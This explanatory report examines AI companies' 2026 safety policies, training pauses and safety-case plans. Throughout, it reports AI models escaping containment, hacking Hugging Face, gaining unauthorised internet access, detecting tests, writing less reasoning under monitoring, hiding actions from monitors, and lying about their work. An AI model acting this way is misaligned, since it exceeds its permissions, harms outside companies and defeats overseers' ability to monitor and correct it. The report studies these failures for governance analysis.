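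In a later essay, Bensinger claimed that many machine-learning researchers put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He thought they implicitly assumed that everything would go well and that nothing had to change until there was "overwhelming evidence to the contrary". He noted that 48% of respondents to the 2022 ESPAI gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, but that researchers' public discussions didn't sound at all as if so many of them believed this.

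The surveys fit Bensinger's claim reasonably well, since most respondents want more safety research but oppose a halt. But no survey included a question about who should have the burden of proof, so he is relying on his impression of a field he strongly disagrees with. Researchers may also put little trust in abstract arguments, and not believe their own survey answers firmly enough to act on them. If so, they are waiting for a kind of evidence that the safety literature has rarely offered, rather than knowingly risking everyone's lives. They might respond quickly if they saw such evidence.

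If Bensinger is right, agreement that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built could have almost no practical effect. A researcher could sincerely accept this requirement but refuse to call any AGI dangerous until the evidence was overwhelming, so she would never apply the requirement to a system she wanted to build.

### What would change their minds

Shah told AI Impacts that historical studies of how people dealt with new technologies, or evidence about how AI researchers handle problems, could change his mind. He couldn't think of anything likely to persuade him that AI would turn on people without some earlier attempt at deception. Bengio would want to see a method that demonstrably controls advanced AI. He said in 2024 that no such method existed, even for the systems of the time.

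It is harder to say what would satisfy MIRI. It might well be satisfied if researchers could read a model's goals from its inner workings and use them to predict correctly how a much more capable successor would behave in new situations. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor should become more worried if an AI system kept its access to computers or money despite determined efforts to stop it.

TVW describes incidents in 2026 in which AI models violated their instructions during testing and, in some cases, escaped containment and hacked into real companies. It also mentions simulations in which models reportedly tried to deceive their evaluators.

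Shah predicted that AI would fail visibly before it failed catastrophically, and visible failures have occurred. OpenAI responded roughly as he had said companies would, by pausing its model for long-running tasks and building new tests from the failures. Even the break-in by OpenAI's agents may fit his view, if they were only trying to score well on a test.

But the incidents offer less support for his expectation that developers will remove the causes. OpenAI still depends heavily on keeping its models off the internet during training. This is a sensible precaution, but it contains the model without showing whether anyone has corrected it. We also only know about the failures people noticed, so a long list of them is little evidence of how many went unseen.

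The misbehaviour is not strong evidence for MIRI's view over Shah's either, because both would expect it from early systems. For those who think of AI as a tool, it matters that people regained control each time, but a system breaking into another company without anyone asking it to doesn't fit that view well. A better test of gradual correction will be whether the same kinds of failure come back in more capable models after developers say they have fixed them.

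## What have AI companies promised, and what did they do when it became costly?

Several AI companies have promised in writing to hold a model back if they can't make it safe enough. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both held something back at some sacrifice to themselves. To judge whether these companies think dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before anyone builds it, their actions are better evidence than a survey, because people give up nothing by answering one. But the actions are better evidence about companies than about researchers, since executives make these decisions and their staff may disagree.

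### What the companies promised

The early policies set conditions for halting development and release if a company's precautions couldn't manage the risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies wrote these conditions themselves and can change them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

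A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

One of the criteria for a Critical rating describes something close to AGI. A model meets it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI has therefore promised to stop at roughly the point where an intelligence explosion might begin, unless it has worked out what safeguards it needs.

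OpenAI's staff must also write a report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, matches each to safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work and assesses the remaining risk. The report covers much of what a safety case contains, but the standard is looser than the one Buhl and colleagues sketched. OpenAI requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and sets no numerical limit, such as one in ten million a year. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations that top management can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

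The burden of proof also differs from the nuclear industry's. OpenAI requires these safeguards only once a model seems to have crossed a threshold or to be about to cross one. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated some models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, which narrows the gap a little.

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) paraphrases this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", but omits the conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These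 conditions make the exception fairly narrow, but it would still look odd to most engineers, who don't treat a competitor's lower safety standards as a reason to lower their own.

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework bars the company from releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high, and requires it to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might invalidate that justification. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues similarly expires once a model improves too much. However, OpenAI's rules mostly cover models it releases to the public, so they require an argument for releasing a system more than for building it.

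Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to requiring a safety argument about alignment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to "develop an affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's commitment was more procedural. If a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan, which might not involve stopping.

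In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Fear of being beaten by a rival is the usual reason for rejecting the view that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built. The fear can be sincere, because a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But every company in a close race can give this reason, so a promise with this exception restrains only a company that is well ahead.

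### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI's promises became harder to keep after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI describes its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited set-up fairly quickly and then checked the remaining jobs one by one.

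On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyberattack rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. It acknowledged that before the attack it had not monitored all the training and other work in which models used tools.

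It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to the letter. It continued the Astra training that met its new security requirements and kept a significant number of other jobs paused. The framework allows training to continue only if OpenAI had already specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had. The company had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI already thought Astra might have reached that level while it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

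OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a version to the general public within weeks. It limited access to the strongest hacking abilities and warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

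80,000 Hours describes this release less favorably. The researchers who tested Astra found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI could answer that its argument didn't depend on those tests. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), describes the safeguards around Astra, which include monitoring everything it does and every step of its written reasoning. Such safeguards can support a safety argument whatever the model's goals are. But monitoring a model's reasoning is less useful if the model writes less of it when it detects monitoring, so the testers' finding weakens this argument too.

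A second incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

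Three weeks later METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

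In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

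This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company acted on test results before the model could harm anyone outside. However, a model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was part of the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. The company had released Astra less than a month before, so it still had a new model to sell, and it hoped to train later models from the same base.

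Anthropic held something back in November, which makes five main cases:

| Announced in 2026 | What the company held back | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | A few weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model gained unauthorised internet access | 11 days |
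| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Cancelled |
| November | Anthropic: initial training of its next model | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's plan for safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training. They are the closest any of these companies has come to using the engineers' method for building a model as well as for selling it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the procedure in full.

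Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the team responsible would write a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. Another employee would then look for flaws in the case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent, to which the team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run.

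Under the plan, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and this counts in their performance review. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish what it learned.

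Some of the technical advice deals with models that behave well only because they recognise a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often this happens and block the run if it exceeds set limits. The automated systems that reward a model shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to hide what it is doing.

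The written dissent is a strength, because a person whose job is to find faults is less likely to approve the case without scrutiny. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines don't cover use by staff or release to the public. thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. He thinks the plan is far better than existing practice but doubts that following all of it would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

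OpenAI has since put at least part of the plan into practice. It has introduced safety cases and, by 18 November, had begun requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before its release. It had also built a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, according to IT之家. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in the reviews, which leaves OpenAI considerable freedom to decide who checks what.

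Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against one way of slowing AI development at present. Under this system, outside auditors can halt development if they find a company's safety case for releasing a model unconvincing. One of his objections is that this may stop the company too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expects. A company can also make the world more dangerous without releasing anything, for example if someone steals its research.

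Westover's other main objection applies more directly to OpenAI. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on loose judgement while people around them press for progress, and he expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

OpenAI's plan partly answers the cliff objection, because it applies during training and not only before release. It doesn't address Westover's other objection, and OpenAI's reviewers are less independent than the auditors he has in mind. But his point is more a reason to reject weak safety cases than to reject the claim that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built. Under that claim, companies shouldn't build a model for now if its safety case is weak. Westover fears that they will lower the standard instead.

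### What leaders and staff asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that AI company employees signed in July, asked for the tools for a possible slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The current and former staff whom Palisade Research interviewed were often more alarmed, but their estimates of the danger don't show what they would refuse to build.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in a September essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates its three proposals: companies should give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry should together control the pace of AI, and the US should seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, supported the essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic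 Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Critics worried that tighter rules would give established companies more power over their competitors.

Amodei still thinks a full pause is "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from it. He also believes that companies can build it safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

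Amodei's rule is close to the conditional, but it reverses the burden of proof, so a company can go ahead until something convinces its leaders that safety is impossible. An optimist could sincerely follow it and never stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small.

The law Amodei wants would be much stricter than his own rule. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the authorities could block models that passed certain capability thresholds if their safety had not improved to match. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has started a voluntary wait of 14 days.

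OpenAI's leaders have made stronger statements about superintelligence. Lehane wrote in September that AI is not yet producing its own successors without human help, and that "We should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". This is almost exactly the claim that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built, applied to the system that many researchers fear most.

In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The two wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman was not among the first signatories of the Statement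 on Superintelligence a year earlier.

OpenAI's proposal depends on measuring how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests using tests including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the right next word a one in ten chance, its perplexity is about 10, and a lower number is better. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the numbers are hard to compare between companies. They also don't capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

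### Competition, money and government

Company leaders often say they would slow down more if their rivals did too. 80,000 Hours explains that this is difficult because each week one company waits, others can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. All of them might prefer a slower race, but none wants to slow down first. OpenAI made the same complaint about its September pause, saying the pause had hurt it competitively and it didn't know whether other companies followed comparable standards.

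Companies may also break competition law if they agree to delay their products. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger model, could hold back its next big releases in return. He didn't want Anthropic to announce this, for legal reasons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might make coordination easier.

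The US government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary, recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Lehane accepts that AI companies "largely set their own rules" and wants Congress to pass mandatory ones that apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. That limit would spare small competitors some of the burden that Amodei's critics worry about.

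Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to state policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position is reasonable if rivals would take OpenAI's place, but it makes the company's willingness to stop depend on everyone else stopping too.

Investors also add pressure. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assesses catastrophic risks, as part of what the company called streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI disputes this and told TNW that it had not disbanded the team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

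Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model was a small test of how much investors mind such delays. The company went public on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, and announced the delay on 30 November. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news could explain the rise, but investors evidently didn't panic. Either caution costs companies less than they fear, or investors thought six weeks was too short to matter.

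Amodei calls the delay substantial, because US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between

6 ÷ 52 ≈ 12% and 6 ÷ 26 ≈ 23%

of such a lead. It also costs more progress than it once would have. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, six weeks is now worth about 12 weeks at the old pace. But the delay applies only to the first stage of training for one model, and the company's other research can continue, so the real loss is probably smaller.

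### Did the companies really hold back?

On a generous reading, companies held back in 2026 when they saw evidence of danger. OpenAI slowed work on Astra when it merely couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Anthropic delayed its next model although no particular incident had prompted it to, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Both companies behaved roughly as people who favour gradual correction expect, and gave something up to do so.

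A sceptic would point out that OpenAI made its most disruptive changes only after its agents had attacked another company. Its pauses lasted days or weeks, and it decided for itself when to end them. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only months before it started talking about slowing down, and it chose a delay that would do it little harm.

The sceptic is too harsh about timing, since two of the decisions in the table came before any known harm from the model concerned. But the sceptic is right about who set the terms, which matters more for the conditional. When OpenAI restarted training in October, its case rested largely on containment, and the outside evaluators had not verified its latest fixes. That argument may have been good enough for the models it had, but it would be a poor one for AGI, which might find flaws that neither OpenAI's staff nor its existing models could.

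None of these companies has yet faced the hardest version of this choice. OpenAI lost 11 days in September and Anthropic expects to lose at least six weeks, but a company that insisted on a safety argument before building dangerous AGI might have to wait for years while a rival overtook it. Anthropic's policy since February suggests that it would not wait in that situation, and OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements.
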